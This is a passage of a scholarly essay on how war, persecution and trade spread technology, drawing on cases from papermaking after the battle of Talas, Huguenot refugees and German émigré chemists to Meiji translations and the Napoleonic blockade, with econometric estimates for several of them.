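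Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, questioned whether a battleship of 1906 and a stealth fighter are similar enough for Gilli and Gilli's comparison. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that China also trailed in engines and aerospace software, so their conclusion did not depend on one unusually difficult technology. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) partly attributes China's delay to export controls and patent law, and points to the arms trade as a way for weapons to spread that Gilli and Gilli barely discuss. Brazil, for example, could not have built a dreadnought, but it bought one from a British shipyard and commissioned it within months of Germany's first.

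Before the dispute, Michael Horowitz had written that specific military technologies are not hard to copy and might become easier to loot as armies relied more on commercial technology. Gilli and Gilli quote him as an example of the view they reject. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers*, continued the argument in the journal that had published the original article.

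Some of the disagreement is about what counts as successful copying. Gilli and Gilli ask whether a copier can match the best weapon in existence, but a general may settle for one that is good enough and available in quantity. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese armed forces' current capabilities to absorbed foreign technology, but agrees that advanced technologies are difficult to copy. The evidence on engines is also dated. From about 2021, China fitted new J-20s with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones, and it has since built the aircraft in large numbers. This supports the claim that the last steps are slow, but not that they are impossible.

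Even a perfect copy of an aircraft would not show how its owner uses it. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) describes a report from a US Air Force research institute, which argues that Chinese analysts often misjudge American stealth and that American success came from treating stealth as only one part of an air campaign. An American institute has an interest in thinking so, but tactics are hard to learn from a wreck or a stolen file.

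The complexity argument also applies much less to simple weapons. Several countries have copied Iran's Shahed attack drone, which is attractive because it is cheap and easy to build.

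## People and ideas moved by war

Bayer's machines were of little use to the Winthrop Chemical Company without the German supervisors, because much of what such people know is tacit. A dyer judges by eye when a vat is ready and usually can't turn that judgement into a rule. Someone who follows a written recipe and gets the wrong colour can't tell which step went wrong, but a dyer standing beside him can see the mistake and correct it.

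Governments sought to attract people with tacit knowledge long before economists had a term for it. O'Reagan writes in *British Postwar Scientific Exploitation, Intellectual Property Law, and Tacit Knowledge* that the earliest British patents were meant to entice foreign technicians to come and teach apprentices their crafts. He also quotes a 1948 interview in which J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, said that "the best way to send information is to wrap it up in a person."

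A ruler who wants a foreign expert can hire one, as Chile hired Emil Körner. He can also capture one, or take in someone another ruler has driven out. Force can bring people who would never have come for wages, sometimes thousands of them. But a captive has little reason to teach well, and a refugee may arrive without tools, customers or any knowledge of the local language.

### Captives

In 751, an army of the Abbasid caliphate defeated a Chinese army at the Talas River in Central Asia. The eleventh-century author al-Thaʿalibi wrote that Chinese prisoners from this battle brought papermaking to the Muslim world (Toorawa, *Recreations of the mind*). According to Arab accounts reported in EBSCO's *Papermaking Spreads to Korea, Japan, and Central Asia*, the captors forced the prisoners to teach local artisans in Samarkand. If this is true, the battle spread a technology that centuries of trade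 along the Silk Roads had not.

Jonathan Bloom, a historian of Islamic art who has written a history of paper, thinks the story is unlikely to be factual, mainly because of the dates. People in Samarkand already used paper decades before the battle, according to History of Information's *Did Chinese Prisoners of War Actually Convey Chinese Papermaking to the Arabs*. Archaeologists have found 76 texts in Sogdian, Arabic and Chinese near Panjakent, a short distance east of Samarkand. Some are on paper, and the texts are probably older than the Muslim conquest of the region.

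Chinese papermakers used bast, the inner bark of plants such as mulberry, while Islamic papermakers mostly used rags. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, Bloom also infers from this difference that Central Asians had been making paper long enough to change their materials. This is weaker evidence than the dates, since a captive who could find no mulberry trees might also have turned to rags.

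The Chinese sources don't support the story either. They mention captured weavers, goldsmiths and painters, but no papermakers. Du Huan, one of the prisoners, later wrote about his travels and listed weavers and metalsmiths among his fellow captives. Toorawa allows that some captives could have been papermakers, but he thinks al-Thaʿalibi probably romanticised what happened.

According to Bloom, merchants and Buddhist monks had carried paper west. Sogdian merchants were writing letters on it in the early fourth century, including one addressed to Samarkand. War may still have helped, but through conquest. Arab armies took Samarkand in 712, which put it under the same government as Iraq, and Baghdad had a paper mill by the 790s. Paper took several centuries to spread from China to Samarkand through trade, while papermaking then took less than a century to spread from Samarkand to Baghdad within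 an empire. But the caliph's officials wanted something cheap to write on, and officials in a large peaceful state would have wanted it too.

The Mongol case is better documented because the Mongols moved craftsmen as a matter of policy. Their armies often spared artisans when they killed or enslaved the rest of a city's people, and then divided the artisans among the Mongol princes. *Commodity and Exchange in the Mongol Empire* (1997), by the historian Thomas Allsen, traces some of them. After 1220, weavers from Herat, in present-day Afghanistan, went to Besh Baliq, in present-day Xinjiang. Others went to north China to make the gold brocade that the Mongol court prized. At one settlement, Hongzhou, about 300 households of weavers from the west worked alongside 300 from north China.

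Deporting weavers moves their skill quickly, since they can walk across Asia in a year or two and start work once they have looms. But it can remove the skill from the place they leave. Herat lost its weavers, and the Mongols later let some return to help restore the city. Selling cloth abroad or training a foreign apprentice leaves the original workshop in place.

Some of the fastest Mongol transfers of technology came through requests between allied courts rather than through captives. In 1271, Kublai Khan, who was besieging the Chinese city of Xiangyang, asked his nephew in Iran for engineers who could build counterweight trebuchets, stone-throwing machines more powerful than the ones in use in China. The war made the request urgent. Two engineers came, and the city surrendered in 1273 after a five-year siege. Historians still argue about how much the same armies contributed to the spread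 of gunpowder westward.

Allsen's later book, *Culture and Conquest in Mongol Eurasia* (2001), describes exchanges between China and Iran in medicine, farming, astronomy and cooking. He argues that the Mongols themselves chose which specialists to move, based on what they valued. That helps to explain why some transfers did not last. In 1294, the Mongol government of Iran printed paper money on the Chinese model, with advice from a man who had been a high official in China. Merchants in Tabriz refused to use it, trade stopped, and the government withdrew it after about two months. Printing did not take hold in Iran afterwards, even though the Mongols had brought the technique and people who understood it.

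### Refugees

In October 1685, Louis XIV made Protestantism illegal in France. About 200,000 French Protestants, known as Huguenots, fled, even though the punishment for leaving was prison, slavery or death. Three weeks later, Frederick William, the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia, offered them free use of abandoned houses, loans to start businesses and years of freedom from most taxes. Between 16,000 and 20,000 went to Brandenburg-Prussia, which had about 1.5 million people. A Prussian writer later listed 46 trades that they introduced, including knitting stockings on a loom, though he was writing on the king's orders.

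Hornung (2014), in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, tested whether their skills passed to the Prussians. He combined lists of the Huguenots living in each town in 1700 with a government survey of all 750 textile manufactories in 1802. He then estimated an equation of this form, where the logarithms turn multiplications into sums:

log(output) = a + b1 × log(workers) + b2 × log(looms) + b3 × log(materials) + φ × (Huguenot share of town) + other characteristics of the town

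The number φ measures how much more a manufactory produced from the same workers, looms and materials if its town had taken in more Huguenots. Hornung estimated φ at about 1.5, so each extra percentage point of Huguenots in a town's population in 1700 went with about 1.5 percent more output a century later. Huguenots made up 5.8 percent of the population on average in towns with a colony, which implies an output advantage of around 9 percent.

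Prussian officials may have sent the refugees to towns that were going to prosper anyway. This is less likely because Hornung found that towns with an important textile trade before 1685 were no more productive in 1802 than others. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 had also emptied many Prussian towns, largely through plague, and officials sent Huguenots to fill the empty houses. Plague deaths seem to have depended little on a town's economic prospects, so Hornung also did an analysis using only the part of the settlement pattern that resulted from these losses.

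This gave estimates of φ between about 1.7 and 3.5, depending on which population records he used. They are shaky, because population losses predicted the Huguenot share only weakly. A standard test of that strength gave values from 3.7 to 5.7, and economists usually want at least 10. When Hornung counted Huguenot textile workers instead of all Huguenots, the test value rose to 15.4 and the estimate was close to the one from his simpler method. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, and 1.5 is a reasonable guess at its size.

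The effect lasted a very long time, but it seems to have arrived slowly. Hornung had output figures only for 1802, so he could not date the gain, and the evidence of delay comes from the histories he draws on. Prussian rulers paid Huguenots to set up large manufactories for luxury goods, but many closed soon after the subsidies ended because few Prussians could afford what they made. Lutheran neighbours sometimes refused to buy from the newcomers. The skills spread mainly because royal contracts obliged the Huguenots to train local apprentices, and because craftsmen bought or leased the failed manufactories' equipment and used it in smaller workshops. Even in 1802, manufactories far from a Huguenot colony were less productive than those close to one.

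The evidence for a second wave of refugees is more precisely dated. On 7 April 1933, Germany's new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants who were "not of Aryan descent", including university professors. Ninety-three of the 535 chemists teaching at German and Austrian universities had lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of them later worked in the United States.

*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compares 60 fields of technology in which German Jewish émigré chemists held American patents with 106 fields in which only other German chemists did. It excludes the émigrés' own patents, so the figures measure what Americans invented.

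| Patents by US inventors, per field and year | Before 1933 | After 1933 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| Fields of other German chemists | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

The émigré fields gained about 108 more patents a year than the comparison fields. Controlling for factors such as each field's age and number of foreign patents reduced the difference to 75, or 31 percent of the comparison fields' average.

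The émigrés might have moved into fields that were already about to grow, so Moser and colleagues repeated the comparison using the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when none of them could have been planning an American career. The estimate rose to 71 percent. One possible reason is that American prejudice kept émigrés out of the most promising work. Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of biochemistry, because he looked too Jewish. The results became less precise when the researchers accounted for each field's earlier trend, and they accept that this may mean the basic estimate is too high.

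Patenting in the two groups of fields moved together before 1933, then diverged. The gap was widest in the 1950s and early 1960s, when many of the émigrés were near retirement. The émigrés drew new people into their fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields, but did not make established American inventors more productive. Americans who had shared a patent with an émigré became especially active after 1940, and so did the people who worked with those Americans. Knowledge passed on this way takes decades to spread, but it continues to spread after the first teachers stop teaching.

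The percentages don't show whether the émigrés or the German patents that Congress seized in 1918 had the larger effect. The émigrés' effect looks larger, but the émigré study used much broader fields and a different comparison group.

Refugees are also not necessarily better teachers than ordinary migrants. *Immigrant Communities and Knowledge Spillovers* examines Danes who settled peacefully in the United States when Denmark was a leader in modern dairying. The study draws on Danish records of return visits and the settlers' Danish-language newspapers. It concludes that information was by far the most important way they passed on Danish methods. Huguenots risked prison if they went home to learn the latest French techniques, so refugees' knowledge was more likely to become outdated.

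### Whether persecution counts as war

France was at peace with its neighbours when Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism, and the dismissals of 1933 came six years before the Second World War. To judge the effect of war, we should ask whether the same people would have moved without one. The Protestants who fled France and the people who emigrated after the 1933 dismissals very probably would have, which is a good reason to list persecution separately from war and trade.

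War still shaped where the refugees went and what they could do there. The Thirty Years' War left Prussian rulers desperate for people. A large group of Huguenots who had first settled in Mannheim fled again when French troops captured it in 1689 and moved to Magdeburg, which an earlier war had almost destroyed. In the 1940s, the American atomic bomb project gave émigré physicists such as Hans Bethe and Leo Szilard an urgent use for what they knew. Moser and colleagues could not measure the physicists' contribution, because the work was often secret and rarely patented.

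But war also made it harder for refugees to escape. After it broke out in 1939, the American government demanded stricter guarantees from refugees, including large deposits in American banks, and barely 10 percent of the Jews on the waiting lists could meet them. In 1940 it tightened its visa rules again because it feared enemy agents. A chemist whom the Nazis dismissed in 1933 had six years to leave before the fighting began, but one who waited longer might not have got out at all.

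The two best-measured cases of people bringing skills to a new place involved persecution, so they are evidence about war only if we count persecution as war. Without them, the evidence that war spreads skills quickly by moving people rests mostly on captives and on the occupation of defeated countries. There is no comparable measurement for captives.

### German experts after 1945

After 1945, the Allies could take both documents and people from the same German factories and laboratories, which makes the occupation unusually useful for comparing the two. American teams screened about 3 billion pages and turned tens of millions of them into reports for sale. British teams included engineers from competing firms so that nobody could hide the best discoveries, and the government sent their reports to public libraries.

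British industry soon complained that the reports were not enough. In 1946 the textile firm Courtaulds asked to return to a German plant it had already inspected, because only the technicians there could tell it how to build one of its own. The Association of British Chemical Manufacturers argued that much of the know-how was "impossible to put into words".

These firms had an interest in saying so, because competitors could use a report but would not benefit from a private visit or a hired German. But British officials reached the same conclusion. In 1945 the Board of Trade, the ministry in charge, had suggested placing German experts with individual firms. The Foreign Office successfully objected that knowledge acquired by the state should serve the public good, so the programme set out to help whole industries. By October 1946 the Board of Trade considered the reports "quite insufficient"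 for a new user to set up a process. The government then let investigators stay longer at German plants and required less written reporting from them. O'Reagan finds this change all the more striking because Britain could share reports with the Americans, whose goodwill it needed, but could not share know-how in the same way.

France placed its own students in German laboratories and factories from the start, because French officials worried that a scientist removed from his laboratory became "practically sterile". O'Reagan (2021) describes this as fruitful and says the British and Americans found their own reports relatively ineffective. The Soviet Union instead took about 3,000 Germans in a single night in October 1946, and most of them had gone home by 1958, according to a book review from the Government of Canada.

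Many of the displaced scientists also had too little to do because nobody needed their skills, according to Cassidy (2019) in *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*, a review of O'Reagan's book. Many American microfilms went unread because they had no index, and the Soviet Union shipped home entire buildings that it could not reassemble without blueprints. Much of the German technology turned out to be known already. O'Reagan judges the whole effort only partly successful.

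O'Reagan's evidence comes from archives, so it shows what officials and engineers believed rather than how much anyone's output rose. It is still persuasive, because four governments with different methods ran into the same difficulty within a few years. The arrangements that worked best also gradually became more like trade. The British began to discuss paying German firms and hiring German staff on ordinary salaries, and long contact led to business relationships that benefited both sides. Victory gave access to the factories almost overnight, but learning how they worked still required the cooperation of the people who worked there. O'Reagan concludes that governments should worry less about leaked files and more about keeping scientists moving across borders. This conclusion is also relevant to AI researchers.

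### Laws

An army can impose a law much faster than it can teach a craft. The decision to adopt is one of the four parts of diffusion, and a conqueror makes it for the people he has conquered. A legal code is also already written down. From 1792, French armies occupied parts of western Germany, where they abolished guild privileges and feudal rights and made people equal before the law.

In *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011) asked whether French reforms made the occupied areas richer in the long run. They compared 19 German territories, only some of which the French had occupied, and used the growth of towns as a sign of prosperity. Their sample follows the borders drawn in 1815 and leaves out states too small to give a meaningful figure. Towns appear to have grown faster in the areas the French had occupied, especially after 1850, more than a generation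 after the French had left.

Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign that the French invasion did lasting economic harm. They think the reforms broke the power of elites who opposed economic change, and that the benefit came later, when industry gave people new opportunities. They also conclude more broadly, though other scholars disagree, that outsiders can transplant institutions successfully and that a country doesn't have to evolve its own.

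The comparison covers only 19 territories, so any other difference between east and west could distort the result. Several of the occupied areas had coal or old textile towns, and might have industrialised early whatever their laws. The researchers tried to isolate the effect of the reforms by using French occupation to predict which territories reformed, but this works only if occupation affected growth solely through the reforms. The comparison also can't show whether liberal political ideas took root, and Acemoglu and colleagues leave the effects on democracy aside.

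The French laws lasted longer in some places than in others. The Rhineland kept the French civil code until 1900, even under Prussian rule. In Hanover and Hesse-Kassel, the old rulers came back and restored much of what the French had abolished. Prussia, which France defeated in 1806 but left with its own government, decided in 1807 to abolish serfdom. That looks like the response to a dangerous rival that Waltz predicted. Prussia took several decades to make the change effective in the countryside.

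### Islam

Islam spread through both conquest and trade, over a period long enough to compare them. Within about a century of Muhammad's death in 632, Muslim armies ruled from Spain to Central Asia. No merchants have ever carried a religion that far so quickly. But the armies mainly brought Muslim rulers, and most of the people they conquered kept their old religions for generations. The historian Richard Bulliet used the names in Iranian family trees to date conversions, and found that conversions followed an S-shaped curve, reaching the halfway point roughly two centuries after the conquest.

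*Trade and Geography in the Spread of Islam* (Michalopoulos, Naghavi and Prarolo, 2018) examines trade's role by mapping trade routes from before 600 CE. These routes predate Islam, so Islam can't have created them. The paper finds that Old World countries and ethnic groups closer to the routes have a larger share of Muslims today. Islam also spread well in places that resembled the Arabian Peninsula, where small fertile areas lie among large dry ones.

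Michalopoulos and colleagues conjecture that people in the dry areas of such places could easily raid the caravans of people in the fertile ones, and that Islamic rules gave both sides a reason to keep the peace by promoting trade and redistributing wealth. If they are right, Islam spread partly because it dealt with the conflict that was interrupting trade, so it is hard to credit its spread to conflict or trade alone.

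Their result describes where Islam ended up about fourteen centuries after it began, so it cannot show how fast the religion spread. A religion that took fifty years to cover a region and one that took eight hundred would look the same in their data. Distance to a trade route also cannot distinguish the influence of merchants from that of soldiers, because armies too needed roads, wells and towns to supply them.

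The effect of trade is easier to see in places that Muslim armies from the Middle East never reached. Muslim merchants had been sailing to the islands of what is now Indonesia for several centuries before the first local rulers converted, in the late thirteenth century. Conquest brought Muslim rule to Spain much faster, in less than ten years from 711. But Christian kingdoms later reconquered Spain, forced its remaining Muslims to convert and expelled their descendants between 1609 and 1614, whereas about seven in eight Indonesians are Muslim today.

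## How trade spreads technology

Muslim merchants could pass on their religion by living among their customers, but technology is harder to pass on because a customer can use a machine without learning how to make one. *International Technology Diffusion* (Keller 2001) calls the benefit of using a foreign product a passive spillover and the benefit of acquiring the knowledge behind it an active one. A hospital that imports a scanner can immediately diagnose more patients, but the purchase doesn't bring its country any closer to making scanners. Similarly, a company that buys advanced AI chips can use them without bringing its country any closer to making them.

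Countries at peace learn a great deal from one another. Keller reports estimates by the economists Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum that, around 1988, foreign research accounted for 84 to 89 percent of productivity growth in Germany, France and Britain, about 65 percent in Japan and about 40 percent in the United States. These five countries had not fought one another since 1945. The estimates rest on strong assumptions about how ideas spread, and they don't measure how much of the knowledge came through trade, since people also learn from journals, universities and migrants.

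### Imported machines

If imports spread technology, a country should be more productive when it buys from countries that do a lot of research. Coe and Helpman (1995), in *International R&D spillovers*, tested this on 21 industrial countries and Israel between 1971 and 1990. For each country they added up its trading partners' accumulated research spending, giving more weight to partners that supplied more of its imports:

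foreign research stock = sum over partners of (share of imports × partner's research stock)

They then estimated this equation, in which a differs between countries:

log(productivity) = a + b × log(domestic research stock) + c × log(foreign research stock)

By one estimate, a country with a foreign research stock 10 percent larger was about 0.9 percent more productive. In another version of the estimate, the effect depends on how much a country imports. The same 10 percent increase raises productivity by about 1.1 percent in a country whose imports equal 40 percent of its national income, but by only 0.3 percent where they equal 10 percent.

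*Are International R&D Spillovers Trade-related?* (Keller, 1996) repeated the analysis 1,000 times with random numbers in place of the real import shares. The average estimate of c, the effect of foreign research, rose to 0.157, and the equation fitted the data better. If trade were responsible for the effect, it should have shrunk or disappeared. In one run, the random shares had Canada buying more from Portugal than from the United States, which actually supplied three quarters of Canada's imports in 1990. The estimated effect in that run was the same as with the real shares.

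Coe and Hoffmaister (1999), in *Are There International R&D Spillovers Among Randomly Matched Trade Partners?*, replied that Keller's shares were less random than they looked. With 21 partners, each one usually got a share close to 1/21, so he had more or less taken a simple average of foreign research. When they used weights that varied more, the estimated effect of foreign research on productivity almost vanished. Their reply reasonably defends the claim that foreign research matters, but it gives less support to the claim that trade spreads the benefits, because a simple average ignores whom a country buys from and explained productivity about as well as actual import shares did. Keller later attributed the similar results to the steady rise of both productivity and research in most countries, which would make the two appear related under many different weights.

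*International R&D Spillovers and Institutions* (Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister, 2008) revisited the question with data from 24 countries up to 2004 and statistical methods designed for series that rise together. Foreign research still mattered after accounting for years of schooling. Weighting foreign research by real imports now explained productivity somewhat better than taking a simple average, although Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister acknowledge that the direct comparison mainly reflects how closely the two measures move together.

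Data on individual industries provide a better test. *How Trade Patterns and Technology Flows Affect Productivity Growth*, which covers eight rich countries, attributes a large part of the benefit from foreign research to something other than trade. *Knowledge Spillovers, Trade, and FDI* (Keller 2021), a later survey, describes work by Keller and Ram Acharya that measured the effect of imports separately from this general benefit and found strong evidence that imports add to it. Keller, the best-known critic of the original result, therefore now accepts that imports are one of several ways knowledge spreads.

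### Licences, foreign factories and customers

A licence gives a firm permission to use someone else's technology, usually for a fee. Learning to use it can be expensive even with the owner's help. Keller cites David Teece's study of 26 projects that transferred technology between plants. On average, the transfer itself, including training and extra costs while production started, made up almost a fifth of a project's total cost.

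A foreign firm can also build a factory itself or share one with a local partner in a joint venture. *Trade, Foreign Direct Investment, and International Technology Transfer*, an earlier survey, notes that firms often choose licences or joint ventures because local policy rules out full ownership, but does not settle which of the two teaches local firms more. Keller reports that in China, after it joined the World Trade Organization, joint ventures had stronger spillovers than factories wholly owned by foreigners. A joint venture gives local managers and engineers daily contact with the foreign firm's methods, which is roughly what French officials wanted when they placed their students in German factories.

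Economists have tried to measure whether local plants become more productive after contact with foreigners. Keller's survey includes the following results.

| Contact with foreigners | Place | Change in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| More competition from imports after tariff cuts | Chile, 1970s | Up 3 to 10% |
| Starting to export | Nine African countries | Up about 25% |
| Starting to export | Chile, 1996–2007 | Up 15 to 25% |
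| Starting to export | Colombia, Mexico and Morocco | No clear gain |
| Supplying a multinational for the first time | Costa Rica, 2010–2015 | Up 4 to 9% |
| Foreign firms' share of an industry's jobs rises from 0 to 10% | Venezuela, 1976–1989 | Down almost 3% |

Local plants in Venezuela probably became less productive because foreign firms took their customers, leaving them to spread their fixed costs over fewer goods, and not because their managers lost any knowledge. Estimates of spillovers also depend on how foreign activity is measured. Keller and Stephen Yeaple found that foreign investment accounted for as much as 19 percent of productivity growth in American manufacturing between 1987 and 1996. Their estimate of the spillover was about ten times larger when they counted a foreign firm's workers in each of its main industries rather than assigning them all to one.

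Rivalry is less of a problem in the Costa Rican case, because a multinational does not compete with its suppliers and wants them to improve. Around 3,700 firms there became suppliers to multinationals for the first time, and their productivity rose after a couple of years. They had to improve their quality control, change where they bought materials and hire more skilled workers. Many also made their existing staff work harder, which raises measured productivity without spreading any knowledge.

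Apart from the couple of years in Costa Rica, these estimates provide little evidence of how fast trade spreads technology. They measure how much productivity rose, and a factory can become more productive without adopting a technology whose arrival a historian could date.

### Printed knowledge in Meiji Japan

Printed manuals can spread technical knowledge to people who never meet a foreigner, if they can read them. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84 percent of the world's technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 books were in Arabic.

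A language barrier slowed the creation of Japan's first cotton mill. The lord who wanted it owned an English book on spinning, but his adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu, could read Dutch but not English. Translating the book into Dutch took a year, and the mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired Ishikawa.

Translators into Japanese also lacked words for things like the telegraph, and each might invent a different term. The government responded by publishing an English-Japanese dictionary in 1862 and a much larger one in 1871. It also employed at least 74 percent of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885. Japanese libraries hold 8 translated Western technical books published before 1860 and 608 published through 1900. The national library's whole stock of technical books in Japanese grew from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890.

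Juhász and colleagues tested whether the books helped industry by working out which industries had most to learn. They compared the vocabulary of 460 English-language manuals with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. The score for each industry is

similarity = sum of (p × m) / (√(sum of p²) × √(sum of m²))

where p is the weight of a word in the patents, m is its weight in the industry's manuals, and each sum runs over all the words. The score would be 0 if the two had no words in common and 1 if they used the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored 0.146 and lead 0.007, which makes sense because the new British machines transformed spinning and did little for lead.

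Between the early 1880s and about 1910, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher, and productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster. The timing also fits, because from 1875 to 1880, before most of the books existed, the high-scoring industries had slower export growth than the others. Their advantage became clear only in data extending to 1895, 37 years after Japan opened to trade.

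Other poor countries showed no such pattern. Countries that spoke one of the four main technical languages did better than the rest on this measure, but the estimated effect for them was close to zero, which is only modest support for the theory. Japan was also changing in other ways when the books arrived. Between 1874 and 1890, the share of boys in elementary school rose from about 40 to 91 percent. The government hired 2,400 foreigners as teachers and advisers because Japan needed what a purchasing agent for the previous government had called "a live machine" as well as a dead one. The books may have been necessary, but they probably weren't enough without people who could demonstrate what was in them.

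Fear had much to do with the government's effort. Britain's defeat of China in the First Opium War (1839–1842) convinced some Japanese officials that they had to learn Western science. They did little until American warships arrived in 1853 to demand that Japan open to foreigners. The government then quickly set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to prepare dictionaries. Sakuma Shozan, a leading reformer, wanted everyone in Japan to be able to read about "the enemy's conditions".

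Threat motivated Japan to acquire foreign technology, but Japan did so mostly through commerce, by buying books, importing machines and hiring foreigners. Even the trade began under threat, since Japan had not wanted it. But the threat alone can't explain the result, because China lost the war that frightened Japan and did not make a comparable effort. Juhász and colleagues point to money as one reason. By 1884, a new land tax had helped Japan collect about eight times as much revenue per person as China. Even under threat, Japan needed about thirty years to build up a large technical literature after starting on the dictionaries soon after 1853.

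### Firearms in Japan

Japan had taken much less time to learn gunmaking three centuries earlier. By the usual account, a Chinese ship carrying Portuguese merchants reached Tanegashima, a small island south of Kyushu, in 1543. The island's lord bought two matchlocks, guns fired by a smouldering cord, and told a smith to copy them. The smith could forge a barrel but could not close its rear end securely, apparently because Japanese smiths did not use screws. A foreign gunsmith who came the next year showed him how. A merchant from Sakai, a port near Osaka, learned the craft on the island and took it home, and Sakai became one of the main centres of gunmaking.

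Much of this story comes from a 1606 chronicle written for the lord's family, so it may exaggerate the family's part. Some historians think traders and pirates brought similar guns to other Japanese ports around the same time. Either way, the guns came by sea with people who had something to sell, not with a foreign army.

Japan was then in the middle of more than a century of civil war, so its lords had a use for guns and were fighting with them by about 1550. Mass use came about thirty years after guns arrived, at Nagashino in 1575, when Oda Nobunaga, the most powerful of the lords, deployed a large body of gunners behind wooden fences against the Takeda clan's cavalry. The traditional figure is 3,000 guns, though some historians prefer 1,000.

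Europeans had used matchlocks since the fifteenth century, so most of Japan's adoption lag had already passed when the Portuguese arrived. Fighting among Japanese lords could not have shortened that wait. Long-distance trade ended it, although the Portuguese had gained their trading base at Malacca, in present-day Malaysia, by conquering it in 1511. Trade also sped up copying by bringing a teacher, and Japan's skilled metalworkers learned to make the gun in a year or two. Americans took nearly a decade to copy the German method of making ammonia, but a matchlock is far simpler to copy than a chemical process.

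War led Japan's lords to buy guns sooner and shortened the time from the first copies to mass use. Hunters would have wanted some guns in peacetime, but probably not thousands at once. After the civil wars ended in the early seventeenth century, demand fell, and Japanese gun design changed little for the next two hundred years. But war alone was not enough, since simpler guns of a Chinese type had probably reached Japan before 1543 and had not caught on, even though the lords were already fighting. Even after the armies had their own gunsmiths, they depended on merchants, because Japan imported much of its saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder.

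### What a buyer of weapons learns

The arms trade combines the effects of war and trade, because governments that fear an enemy buy weapons from foreign firms. By the usual definition, Brazil's adoption lag for the dreadnought ended when it began using the ship it had bought from Britain, so the arms trade appears to spread technology extremely fast.

The buyer of a weapon learns what it can do, how to operate it and usually how to make routine repairs, since the seller has to teach at least that much. The buyer's officers can start working out tactics. But the buyer does not necessarily learn how to manufacture the weapon or why its designers rejected the alternatives. The seller has good reason to withhold this knowledge, because a customer who can make the next weapon will not need to buy it.

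Iran bought 79 American F-14 fighters in the 1970s. After the revolution of 1979, the United States stopped supplying parts. Iranian engineers kept some of the aircraft flying for decades by stripping others, buying parts secretly and making what they could. They learned a good deal about maintenance this way, but they never built a new F-14.

A buyer can also pay to learn more. In 1910, Japan ordered the battlecruiser Kongō from the British firm Vickers and arranged for Japanese engineers to study its construction at the shipyard. Japanese yards then built three more ships to the same design, and all three were in service by 1915, less than two years after Kongō. Japan never bought another large warship abroad. But Japan already had yards that could build big ships and engineers who could understand what they saw, and Brazil had neither when it bought its dreadnoughts.

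## How war slows the spread of knowledge

Japanese engineers learned to build battlecruisers at Vickers because Britain, then Japan's ally, let them into the shipyard. Enemies don't give each other that access, and they usually stop most of their trade and scientific correspondence as well. A government at war may therefore want its enemy's technology more than it did in peacetime but have fewer ways to learn about it.

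### Lost trade

Economists often predict the trade between two countries with a gravity model, in which trade rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them. Glick and Taylor (2005), in *Collateral Damage*, added war to such a model, using about 250,000 yearly trade figures for pairs of countries between 1870 and 1997. Without its minor terms, their equation was

log(trade) = a + b × log(product of national incomes) + g0 × (at war this year) + g1 × (war ended 1 year ago) + ... + g10 × (war ended 10 years ago)

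Each pair of countries has its own a, so g0 to g10 measure how a pair's trade during and after a war differed from its trade in peacetime. The estimate of g0 was -1.78, so trade during a war was e^(-1.78), or about 17 percent, of what it would otherwise have been. Trade was still 42 percent below normal five years after the war, and 21 percent below after eight. It took about a decade to recover, so a four-year war would reduce trade between the enemies for about fourteen years.

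Neutral countries could in principle pass goods and news between the two sides, but they lost trade with the countries at war too.

| Wars | Trade lost between enemies | Trade lost between a country at war and a neutral |
|---|---|---|
| All wars, 1870–1997 | 83% | 12% |
| First World War | 95% | 42% |
| Second World War | 94% | 65% |

The wartime estimates rest on only 206 of the yearly figures, because many countries have no trade or income data for the years they were fighting. Glick and Taylor also tested whether countries that trade little are more likely to fight each other. They found that trade helped to explain which countries fought but not when, and allowing for this made the estimated loss slightly larger. The published version, Glick and Taylor (2010), also reports large and lasting losses.

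War probably reduces knowledge by less than it reduces trade, because factory workers keep what they have already learned from foreign machines. But a war that stops a country from importing machines also stops visits from the fitters who install them.

### French cotton under the Napoleonic blockade

Losing trade can also speed up the adoption of a technology. Réka Juhász found a clear case in France during the Napoleonic Wars. Napoleon's navy was too weak to blockade British ports, so in 1806 he closed the Continent's ports to British goods. Smugglers brought the goods in through places such as Gibraltar, Malta and the North Sea island of Heligoland. Northern France, which had been a short voyage from Britain, became much harder to supply, while the routes to southern France changed much less.

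Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, calculated the cheapest route from London to each French department before and during the blockade. She counted a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land, because shipping was so much cheaper. The average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 land kilometres. She then compared 88 departments in 1803 and 1812 with this equation, where a differs between departments and d between years:

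spindles per 1,000 people = a + d + 33.11 × log(distance from London)

A department whose distance from London doubled would gain about 23 more mechanised spindles per 1,000 people than one whose distance stayed the same. Across the French Empire, the number of spindles rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. In 1803 the two departments with the most spindles were around Lyon, but by 1812 the top two were on or near the Channel coast. Spinning declined along the Spanish border, where British yarn came in easily.

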